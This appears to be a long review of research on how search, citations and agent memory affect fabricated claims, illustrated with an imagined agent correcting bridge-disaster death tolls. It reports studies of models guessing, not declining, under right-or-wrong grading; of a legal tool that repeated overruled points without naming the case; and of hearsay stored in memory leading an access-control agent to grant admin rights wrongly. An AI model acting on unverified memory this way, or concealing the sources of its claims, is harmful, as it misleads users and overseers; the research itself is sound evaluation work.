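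The 2024 preprint tested five older models on 1,200 questions. GPT-4 with web search made about six statements per answer, and its sources supported 69% of them. If each statement had failed independently, only about 10% of answers would have been fully supported, but 54% were, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain answers. One reason is that the model gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, so every statement in those failed. Support also varied by question type, from close to 80% of answers fully supported for questions based on Mayo Clinic pages to only around 30% for the more open-ended questions from a Reddit forum.

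In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar report a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University of whether AI search tools could find the article that a quotation came from. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave one excerpt per article to eight tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each tool had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results, and they graded the answers by hand.

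Overall, the tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages.

These numbers measure how well the tools identified a source, not whether the source supports a claim. A copy of an article on Yahoo News can support a claim as well as the original does, but Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar wanted the original publisher to get the credit. Provenance also matters for the bridge agent because five sites that reprint one agency report of 7 deaths should count as one source. The test also ran each query only once, and people rarely use search tools to trace an excerpt they already have.

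### Later measurements

Invented links now seem much rarer. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that 1% to 2% of the cited links were invented. These were ordinary conversations, not a repeat of the Tow Center's test, but the contrast with Grok 3's 154 error pages is large.

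Support is still far from complete. Amani and colleagues also ran the same 1,000 prompts through the companies' programming interfaces and checked each claim against several sets of pages. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the platform and setting. Other claims had support from a link elsewhere in the answer, or from a page that the model had found but not cited. For at least 15% to 20% of claims, they found no support on any of these pages. A claim that rests on an uncited page is grounded, but the reader can't tell it from an unsupported one.

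*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research reports that 14 models wrote in answer to 130 questions. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported the facts attributed to them only 39% to 77% of the time. Some of these failures may come from the scoring rule, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a model meant the citation to cover only the last sentence, the rule would count the earlier ones as citation errors.

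Oumi, an AI company, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times on 4,326 factual questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had changed the underlying model. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked but checked support for every claim in the overview, so an overview could fail the support check because of an unsupported aside, even if its answer to the question was well sourced. Oumi also used its own product as the judge. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the official answers were wrong.

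The most recent of these studies looked at AI Overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. Its corrected figure of 56.7% applies to statements with a citation that the classifier could check. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation. Agnoli and colleagues note that an earlier study of non-medical searches found only 11% of claims unsupported. That study used simpler questions and a different judge, so the gap does not show that AI Overviews got worse.

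Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against doctors' lists of what a good answer should contain. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, and these scores had almost no relation to how well the citations supported the text. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stating something wrong. A claim-by-claim check can't find omissions because it only examines what the text says. The bridge agent would notice that its 19:00 post about the rescue worker had left out the official count only if it searched again for anything newer than the interview.

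## How far retrieved evidence reduces fabricated claims

A language model fabricates less when the answer is in its prompt, because it can copy or paraphrase the passage instead of recalling the fact. Recall depends on how often a fact appeared in the training data. A model will rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, since many pages give it, but a local official's birthday may have appeared only once, in an obituary, or never. Retrieval can find that date from a single indexed copy of the obituary. It therefore helps most with rare facts and with facts too recent to be in the training data, such as the death toll from a bridge disaster that happened after the model was trained.

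Most studies of this effect count any wrong answer as a hallucination, including one that a model copied faithfully from a wrong page. Their rates therefore tend to overstate fabrication in the narrower sense used here.

### Why models guess

In an informal test reported in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to both main stages of training.

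Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to produce text with roughly the same frequencies as its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that this can be expected to produce errors even if every statement in the data is true. The proof compares writing statements with an easier task, in which the model's own probabilities sort a mixture of valid and false statements, half of each. The error rates of the two tasks are related:

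$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of generated statements that are wrong, and err<sub>sort</sub> is the share of the mixture that the model sorts wrongly. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements that sound plausible. The last term, *δ*, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, and it is usually small after pretraining. For birthdays, the fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that missorts 10% of statements about birthdays should get at least about 20% wrong when it writes its own.

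For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model fresh from pretraining should have an error rate at least as high as the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appeared once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from an estimator of Alan Turing's. If many facts appeared only once, many others probably never appeared at all.

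Later training could teach the model to decline when it is likely to be wrong, but the usual benchmarks discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance scores more than declining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so the 60% guess scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average, which is worse than the 0 for declining. Their argument for this rule is theoretical, and they did not measure how much fabrication it would prevent.

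Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive. If the search finds nothing useful, a model trained on right-or-wrong tests still has reason to guess.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) contains a hint that models fabricate less when they leave out references they are unsure of. It checked references that ten models generated for academic writing, and the share that were invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5 models wrote 3,555 and 3,293 references, while the others each wrote between 5,393 and 9,117. GPT-5-mini may have had a low rate partly because it was selective in this way, though it may also know the literature better.

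### Search failures and reading failures

An agent with a search tool can fabricate after finding a good passage or after failing to find one. Its overall rate is

$$F = h\,f_{\text{found}} + (1 - h)\,f_{\text{missing}}$$

where *h* is how often the search finds a passage that contains the answer, *f*<sub>found</sub> is the fabrication rate when it does, and *f*<sub>missing</sub> is the rate when it doesn't.

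Suppose the bridge agent answers 1,000 questions about accidents. It finds a good passage for 800 of them and fabricates answers to 2.5% of those, or 20 questions. For the other 200, it fabricates 35% of the time, or 70 answers. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.09, or 9%. Search failures account for a fifth of the questions but 78% of the fabrications. Halving the reading errors with a better model would therefore lower the rate only to 8%, while halving the search failures with a better search tool would lower it to about 5.8%.

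Declining to answer can reduce the rate without improving either. Suppose that the agent normally also gives 60 right answers without a good passage, from memory or indirect clues, and declines the remaining 70 questions. With a good passage, it gets 760 right and declines 20. The table compares this behaviour with two stricter policies. In the third row, a program tries to detect when the answer is missing. It stops the agent from answering in 80% of those cases, but also in 5% of the cases where the passage was good.

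| Policy | Right | Fabricated | Declined | Fabricated share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as usual | 820 | 90 | 90 | 9.9% |
| Always decline without a good passage | 760 | 20 | 220 | 2.6% |
| Decline when an imperfect detector says so | 734 | 33 | 233 | 4.3% |

Even the imperfect detector removes almost two thirds of the fabrications, but it also removes 86 right answers. That loss is acceptable for an agent that posts death tolls, but perhaps not for one that answers trivia questions.

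The numbers are invented, and *f*<sub>missing</sub> is the hardest to guess. It may differ from the model's rate without search, because an irrelevant passage can mislead the model.

### The same model with and without retrieval

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) made the clearest early measurement in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. They trained versions of BART-Large, a 400-million-parameter model, to chat about general topics with or without passages from Wikipedia. Researchers from the same lab then judged 100 replies on topics absent from the training conversations, marking whether each contained some correct knowledge and whether it contained anything false.

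| Version | Passages | Some correct knowledge | Something false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 34.1% | 68.2% |
| RAG-Sequence: uses one passage for a whole draft, then averages over drafts | 5 | 94.9% | 9.6% |
| RAG-Token: blends passages at every token | 5 | 93.2% | 17.0% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 88.7% | 21.5% |
| FiD-RAG: encodes passages separately, then reads them together | 5 | 96.1% | 7.9% |
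| FiD-RAG | 25 | 81.4% | 19.8% |

In one conversation, the version without retrieval wrote that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. The retrieval versions gave his real birth year, 1977. One of them also called him the current manager of Monaco, which was true when the copy of Wikipedia was made but not when the paper came out.

Increasing the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 25 raised the share of FiD-RAG's replies that contained false information from 7.9% to 19.8%, perhaps because the model mixed up details from different pages. Developers can easily fix this by giving the model fewer passages, but the search then has to rank the right one near the top.

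The size of the main effect may not carry over to current systems. BART-Large encoded very little factual knowledge, so retrieval from Wikipedia could improve it more than it could a modern model. The raters also saw the retrieved passage that best matched each reply, so they could probably tell which replies came from a system with retrieval.

OpenAI has published figures for a much stronger model. According to *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post relaying Mashable's report of the company's documentation, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, which fell when the model could browse the web. Aigazine's summary of the system card (the safety document published with a model) gives a lower figure, with at least one major error in 5.8% of responses. Aigazine's figures are also lower for GPT-5 (7.3%, against 16.8% in the blog post) and GPT-5.1 (8.8%, against 12.7%). The two sets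 must come from different test conditions, and the lower set may well be the one with browsing. If so, search roughly halved GPT-5.2's error rate, which would be a large improvement but much smaller than the eightfold drop in the best 2021 result.

Aigazine also reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2's individual claims were wrong. The rate per response is higher because one error counts against the whole response. If each claim independently had a 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with seven claims would contain an error about 5.5% of the time. A short correction about a bridge is therefore less likely to contain an error than a long note from the same model.

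GPT-5.2 is now several versions old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven most important safety points about that model's launch, none of which concerns factual accuracy. Claude Mythos Preview scored better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty, according to the summary of Anthropic's system card in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Anthropic tests factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations", which are presumably errors about material in the prompt. This distinction helps in judging search, because a retrieved passage can prevent a factual error but also gives the model more text to misreport.

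### Passages that lack the answer

Dong and colleagues highlight a surprising finding from the research they reviewed, that the quality of an answer correlates only weakly with the relevance of the retrieved passages. It depends instead on whether the passages are informative, because a passage can be on the right subject and still not answer the question.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea precise by defining context as sufficient if the retrieved passages contain enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a program can apply the test without knowing the truth. In the bridge example, a noon article that gives 7 deaths is sufficient context, although 7 is wrong. Three undated articles that give 4, 7 and 6 are insufficient because nothing in them favours one number. They would be sufficient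 if one of them explained that officials had corrected the toll to 6.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then tested several models on 452 questions about facts that change over time and on two sets of 500 questions, many requiring facts from several pages. In one of those sets, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, even though the dataset supplied the passages.

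Supplying passages raised the share of correct answers overall. It also made the models decline less often:

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, because a model should stop declining once it has the answer. But with retrieval, the models also more often gave wrong answers when they should have declined. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text in the prompt, useful or not, makes a model more confident. Gemini surely knew some of the answers, so its 100% rate of declining probably reflects how it reacted to the instructions, and the fall to 18.6% is a poor measure of overconfidence.

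These models are old, but a test from January 2026 found the same weakness in newer ones. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) gave models a collection of documents about a simulated world, which they could not know from training. Half of the 300 questions in each run asked about facts in the documents, and half asked about facts that did not exist. The results average 32 runs:

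| Model | Right when the fact was there | Fabricated when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.8% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.7% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 90.1% | 18.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 found facts that were in the document almost as reliably as GLM-4.5, but made up facts that were missing eight times as often. The newer GLM-4.6 did worse than GLM-4.5 at both. A developer who tests only how well a model answers questions from a document would learn little about what it does when the document has no answer.

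Joren and colleagues tested a method for withholding answers selectively. A smaller model labels the context as sufficient or not, and the main model estimates the probability that its own answer is right. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) combines the two signals into a predicted risk of hallucination, and the system withholds any answer whose risk is above a threshold, which the developer can set to suit the task. They chose this over declining every question with insufficient context because their models still got 35% to 62% of those questions right, sometimes because a yes-or-no question gave them a fifty-fifty chance and sometimes because they filled a small gap from memory.

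Adding the extra signal to the model's confidence raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions the system chose to answer. The best results were on HotpotQA, one of the multi-page sets, where the gain over confidence alone was more than 10% for Gemma 27B at the strictest settings and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. The extra signal did not help on the harder multi-page set, where Gemma got 18.4% right overall.

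Smaller open models trained on examples whose correct response was "I don't know" often gave more right answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. For one of them, Mistral 3, the training could increase refusals while reducing right answers. Filtering the answers afterwards seems safer, since it leaves the model unchanged.

### Legal research tools

Courts have punished some lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT made up. Publishers responded with search tools that they said would avoid the problem. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such promises with 202 legal questions, which they registered publicly in advance so that they could not later pick the ones the tools got wrong.

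They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused, or if it was correct but gave no source. Legal experts graded every answer by hand, and a second grader agreed with the first on 85.4% of a sample of 48. The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
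|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

All three legal research tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without search, so retrieval helped. But Westlaw and Practical Law answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy. Practical Law, which searched only its publisher's own practice articles, had a low overall hallucination rate mainly because it answered so few questions. Declining to answer is an efficient way to reduce fabrication only if the tool declines the questions it would have got wrong.

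Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to include an error.

For each hallucinated answer, Magesh and colleagues compared the text with the documents the tool had retrieved and looked for likely causes. An answer could have several:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
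| The source did not apply (wrong court, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly from the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

As in the invented calculation above, poor searches contributed to more of Lexis+ AI's errors than poor reading did. Poor reading was the larger problem for Westlaw. The documents it retrieved often looked relevant, but the model sometimes stated the opposite of what the court had decided, or mistook one side's argument for the ruling. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

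Lexis+ AI's search failed when Magesh and colleagues asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It returned a real case by a different judge. The plaintiff was named Luther and the text used the word "judge" several times, so its embedding was probably close to the question's. There was no good passage to find, so the system should have declined to answer.

The study measured these failures but did not test any remedy. It did find signs that one safeguard may have backfired. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and its AI tool appeared to avoid citing them. In several answers, however, the tool repeated a point from an overruled case without naming the case, which made the error harder to catch. An agent that hid links to outdated articles but kept their death tolls would make its errors harder to catch in the same way.

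The rates describe products from spring 2024, built on models that are now far out of date, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. Magesh and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult questions, so the products might have done better on a lawyer's everyday searches. The study is still strong evidence against the claim that retrieval alone eliminates hallucination.

### Errors with the right passage at hand

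LLMs can hallucinate even when a user supplies the documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found at least one hallucination in 12 of 40 answers about the same set of documents. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini but 13% for NotebookLM, a Google product that cites the passages it uses. The paper suggests that this design grounds answers better. However, NotebookLM and ChatGPT gave only 15 answers each, and the difference between them (2 answers with hallucinations against 6) could easily be chance.

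Sometimes an answer contradicts an accurate retrieved passage. Magesh and colleagues asked Practical Law when the "undue burden" standard applies to abortion laws. The US Supreme Court had abandoned that standard in 2022. All three articles the tool cited discussed the change, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. The answer still described the old standard as current law.

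The model may have relied on its training data, in which decades of text described the old rule, instead of the articles. Magesh and colleagues raise this possibility for legal tools in general. This is hard to confirm because the products list the documents they retrieve but not which excerpts reach the model. The excerpts may have left out the sentence about the change, or the model may have misread it.

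Models mostly follow the passage when they have no competing memory, as they did with the planted answers in FutureBench. Overriding the passage should therefore be rare for a new death toll and more likely for an old fact that recently changed. If a different agency took over the bridge last year, the agent might read the new agency's name in an article and still write the old one.

A model can also add something from memory that is correct but absent from its sources. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) looked for this in agents that explored databases of company filings, health records and other data, then reported their findings. In a sample of those findings, most models added no outside facts. The rate of such additions was 0.61% for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.08% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and they did not make the models noticeably more accurate on the benchmark. These figures exclude false additions.

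To reduce both contradictions and additions, the agent could check each sentence against its cited passage before posting. A classifier as strict as HallOumi would catch most unsupported sentences, but it would also reject about a quarter of the supported ones. The check would catch "four people died" when the linked official statement gives 6, but it would miss an error copied from an outdated article.

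## Using past experience as advice, not as a source of facts

As noted earlier, a record of a past task can guide what an agent checks, but it isn't evidence of what is true now. Suppose the bridge agent answers another post at 19:00 and finds these entries in its experience store:

| Entry | What it can guide | What it can prove about the death toll |
|---|---|---|
| "Before posting a death toll, look for an official count." | The next search | Nothing |
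| "At 13:15 I posted that 7 people died. I withdrew the post at 18:40." | A check for a newer figure | Nothing, except that the agent once posted 7 |
| "Seven people died in the bridge collapse." | Very little | Nothing, although it reads like a news report |

The last entry is the most dangerous because it has lost its source, its time and any doubt that came with it.

Advice can also go out of date, including the earlier lesson about where the police post their counts. But the agent has to open the page to follow that lesson, a check it skips if it copies a death toll from memory into a post.

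### How EvoNote writes a correction

EvoNote is similar to the imagined bridge agent, but it corrects posts about health. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its design for Community Notes, the system on X in which users write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Of the 48,295 health notes the researchers collected, only 13.1% had enough ratings for a verdict. For those, the first note typically appeared six to seven hours after the post, and the verdict took roughly another six to seven hours.

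The agent handles each post in six steps:

1. It turns any image or video into a caption, so that the whole post is text.
2. A claim analyser lists the main claims, the questions to answer and the evidence needed. Its instructions forbid it to judge whether the claims are true.
3. A note writer gathers evidence one action at a time. It can run up to 5 searches and open up to 12 pages, within a limit of 15 steps.
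4. After at least one search and one page visit, it can write a note or abstain. The limit is 280 characters, with each link counted as one, and the note can link only to pages the agent has opened.
5. A judging model reads the whole trajectory and rates it unsatisfactory, satisfactory or excellent. An excellent note does more than correct the claim, for example by explaining why the correction matters.
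6. Another model call turns the trajectory and the verdict into lessons. A failure yields mistakes to avoid, a satisfactory note yields improvements, and an excellent one yields strategies to reuse.

All the language-model roles apparently run on MedGemma-27B, a medical model whose weights stay fixed. The only thing that changes is the store of lessons, each of which has three parts:

$$m = (\text{trigger}, \text{strategy}, \text{phase})$$

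Each lesson's trigger is a kind of post, such as one that uses a statistic to imply that a treatment caused harm. Its strategy is an instruction for handling such posts, and its phase is the stage of work when the instruction applies (claim analysis, evidence gathering or writing). At each stage, the agent retrieves up to four lessons for that phase, choosing those whose triggers share the most words with a summary of its current situation.

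The note writer's prompt describes this memory as "strategy guidance, not a source of factual answers". It also instructs the writer not to dismiss a lesson just because it doesn't settle the claim.

In one example, a post showed a headline about a 143,233% surge in fatal cancers among vaccinated Americans, supposedly based on official data. The agent retrieved a lesson that advised checking for broader data when a post uses anecdotes to imply that a treatment causes harm. It searched for the official figures and opened a fact-check it found. Its note said the number came from a flawed calculation using VAERS, a US database of reported vaccine side effects. The judge rated the note only satisfactory because it didn't explain why the calculation was misleading.

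The agent then saved three lessons, which were to find out how such a statistic was calculated, to explain why the data can't establish a cause, and to suggest that readers consult a professional about personal medical decisions. None contains the figure or the finding that it was false, so an agent that met the same claim would have to look it up again. One lesson does contain a fact, since it names VAERS as an example of data that can't prove causes. That fact is well established, but a model could save a false one in the same form.

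The rule about links also doesn't ensure that every claim is supported, because it requires only that the agent opened the linked page. The finished note claims that the surge is false, that the number came from misused data, and that the health authorities reported no such surge, but the agent listed support for only the second claim. The linked page may well support the other two.

### How much EvoNote's memory helped

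Fu and colleagues tested the agent on 1,200 posts, split equally among text, image and video. They processed the posts in date order, so the agent could learn only from earlier ones, and limited its searches to pages available when a person wrote the original note.

The table compares the full system with three reduced versions. The frozen version kept the lessons from an earlier set of about 60 posts and added no more. "Evidence correct" is the share of notes that met the length limit, cited relevant evidence and represented it accurately. A helpful note also had to pass a final check on whether it gave readers useful context.

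| Version | Evidence correct, text | Evidence correct, images | Evidence correct, video | Helpful, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing memory | 89.25% | 86.75% | 90.50% | 81.17% |
| Frozen memory | 80.25% | 85.25% | 78.25% | 73.17% |
| No memory | 80.50% | 77.25% | 82.00% | 71.83% |
| No memory or claim analysis | 74.25% | 74.50% | 73.50% | 67.00% |

The system produced about 112 more helpful notes with growing memory than with no memory. That is a large gain given that its model never changes, although the team ran each version only once. The frozen memory did little for text posts and made video posts worse, so a few dozen early lessons were not enough.

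The experiment is stronger evidence for better use of sources than for better style. The judge that guides the lessons assesses whether notes are understandable, meaningful, usable and trustworthy. A separate judge compared the finished notes with human ones on the same four qualities and preferred EvoNote's 89.6% of the time. The agent therefore learned from the same criteria it was tested on, and nearly a third of its lessons about writing concern adding a safe next step for the reader. The evidence check did not reward these qualities, so the improvement on that check is harder to attribute to this overlap.

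Models still did nearly all the judging. A model's verdicts shaped the lessons, GPT-4.1 checked the evidence, and a smaller model trained on human ratings decided whether each note was helpful. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of notes, at least two of the three human raters chose EvoNote's note 95 times, while the judging model chose it 86 times, so the model was not biased toward EvoNote in that sample. But the raters compared the notes' quality, which is a different task from checking each note against its sources.

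Fu and colleagues also looked at whether the gain depended on having seen a similar case. For 38 posts with no sufficiently similar earlier case, EvoNote beat the human note 86.84% of the time both with and without memory. For posts that had one, memory raised the win rate by 5.1 points if the closest match was less than about six months old, and by 4.3 points if it was older.

This pattern is consistent with the agent reusing relevant experience, but 38 posts are too few to show that memory was useless for new kinds of claim. Each post accounts for 2.6 points, so a difference of two posts would have produced a gain about as large as the others. The similarity test was also lenient, since a fifth of randomly paired cases would have passed it.

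EvoNote's results seem to conflict with the Anti-Persistence experiments, in which stored lessons did worse than stored trajectories. EvoNote, which stores lessons, beat ExpRAG, which retrieves whole trajectories and wrote helpful notes for only 65.75% of posts using the same medical model. But EvoNote beat ExpRAG even without memory, so its other parts must account for much of the difference. EvoNote's lessons may also do less harm because each applies to only one stage and the agent collects new evidence for every post.

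The test leaves out two problems that the bridge agent would face. Users had already flagged every post as misleading, so the results do not show whether the agent would leave accurate posts alone. The searches also ended several hours after a typical post appeared. Evidence about a health claim usually exists by then, but an official death toll may not exist yet when people begin arguing about it.

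Wrong lessons are a risk too. The update rule only adds to the store:

$$M_k = M_{k-1} \cup \Delta M_k$$

Here *M<sub>k</sub>* is the store after post *k*, and *ΔM<sub>k</sub>* is the set of new lessons. After 1,200 posts the agent had 4,277 lessons for its note writer and no procedure for removing any of them. If the judge approves a bad note, the lesson from it stays, and the agent could write more notes like it through error reproduction. Fu and colleagues recommend auditing, revising and deleting lessons in real deployments, and having people review the notes before publication.

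### Learning where to search and how to cite

Experience can also help an agent choose where to search. *SEGMEM-RAG* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues) describes an agent that can search 18 collections, including legal texts, medical articles and Wikipedia. The agent sees only a number and a short description for each collection. After every search, it judges whether the passages contained useful evidence and saves that judgment with a short explanation.

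The agent's memory has three layers. The first holds rules, for example that searching technical manuals tends to work for questions about software versions. The second describes each collection's strengths and gaps, and the third logs individual searches and their results. The agent also counts each collection's failures and runs trial queries on collections it has rarely used.

The tests used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 questions from each dataset. Natural Questions and PopQA are sets of general-knowledge questions, and the score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

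| Version | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47.8 | 54.2 |
| No judgement of each search | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| No memory | 31.7 | 32.3 |
| Search every collection, no learning | 47.1 | 64.2 |

Memory made a large difference when the agent had to choose where to search. Searching every collection did almost as well as the full system on Natural Questions and much better on PopQA, although the full system had a slightly higher average across five general-knowledge sets. Learning where to search therefore makes most sense when searching everywhere would be too slow or expensive. The bridge agent could check the police, the rescue service and a few newspapers every time.

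This kind of memory follows the principle well, because a wrong preference wastes a search but doesn't put a false fact in the agent's answer. However, a recorded failure can become out of date. If the bridge agent finds no death toll on the police website at 13:15, it might learn to avoid the site and then miss the official count at 18:40. For breaking news, it should record that the page had no count *yet*.

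R2-MGA, a system by Ji and colleagues, uses memory to learn how to write. It stores complete past answers, assessments and revision plans. At each stage it retrieves the closest match, has a model explain the reasoning behind it, and shows both to the writer as a worked example. The system greatly improved citations but barely improved correctness, and the same imbalance appears on a set of questions that need long explanations. With GPT-4, citation recall on those questions rose from 44.0% to 69.8%, while the correctness score rose only from 14.2% to 18.2%.

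A worked example carries more risk than an EvoNote lesson because it includes an old question, its documents and its answer. In Ji and colleagues' example of a good match, an agent answering a question about the top goalscorer of all time in men's football retrieves an old question about the top goalscorer in men's international football. The form of the answer transfers, but the two questions could have different answers, and the agent might copy the old name because it is now in the prompt. A bridge agent that used its "seven died" post as a model of good citation would run the same risk with the old number. It could avoid this by replacing names and numbers in the example with blanks.

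### When a remark becomes a fact

The principle fails when the memory system rewrites somebody's claim as a fact and the agent acts on it. Kwon (2026) studied this in *Manufactured Confidence* with an agent that controls access to files. Users can be viewers, editors, admins or owners, in rising order of access. Alice is a viewer, but the memory describes her as an admin. If the agent trusts the memory, it grants requests it should refuse, so its reliance on the memory is easy to measure.

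Kwon first gave five remarks about Alice to Mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. One remark was an aside in a message about a broken coffee machine: "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon." Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." The stored sentence adds a date and reads like a personnel record, with no sign that it came from office chatter. Both products did this with all the remarks.

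Those remarks were casual, but none expressed doubt, so they don't show that the products remove hedges. A test on Zep, which stores facts as a network of dated links, gives more direct evidence. Zep turned rumours such as "rumor has it X was promoted to admin" into plain facts for 11 of 12 people. When the message named a source for the claim, Zep dropped the attribution in all 12 cases. It did not turn claims marked "probably" into plain facts in any of 12 cases.

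Kwon then put different versions of the false claim directly in the agent's prompt. The table shows how often three of the five models wrongly granted access:

| Wording in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same claim, falsely attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 81% | 81% | 68% |
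| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The highest possible figure was 81%, because the false clearance could not cause a wrong grant on the remaining requests. The models' responses depended on how confident the sentence sounded and hardly at all on its supposed source. In a similar test with an agent that approves spending, the source again had little effect, although hedges affected some models less than in the first test.

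"Reportedly" is an exception, which is worrying for news because journalists use the word so often. When Kwon examined the models' explanations, GPT-4o-mini and Llama ignored the word in all 19 cases where they granted access. Sonnet noted the lack of verification in 18 of its 19 cases but still granted access. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three kinds of hearsay, so newer models may handle it better.

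This can happen even when no one lies. In another test, Alice had been an admin but later lost the role. If the same conversation mentioned the change, Mem0 and LangMem both recorded it, and the agent made no wrong grants. If the conversation ended before the change, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The tests were small, with 16 requests for each product, but they show how a memory that was true when saved can cause errors later. A bridge agent that saved "Seven people died" at noon and missed the evening's news would have no sign that its entry was out of date.

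### Where memory systems lose the truth

HaluMem, a 2025 benchmark, finds where a memory system makes errors by testing it at three stages: extracting facts from conversations, updating them when they change, and answering questions. A system that gives a wrong answer may have failed to store the fact, kept an old version, or misused a correct one.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, reproduce these results for existing systems:

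| System | Facts captured | Changes recorded correctly | Changes missed | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Zep | Not reported | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% |

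The answers in neither of the last two columns left out necessary information.

When these systems failed to update a fact, they almost always missed the change rather than inventing a false one. Invented updates made up at most 1.2% of the total. Even MemOS, the best of the five, missed more than a third of the changes. The most likely error in the bridge agent's memory is therefore an old death toll that was once a fair report. A check for invented facts would not find it.

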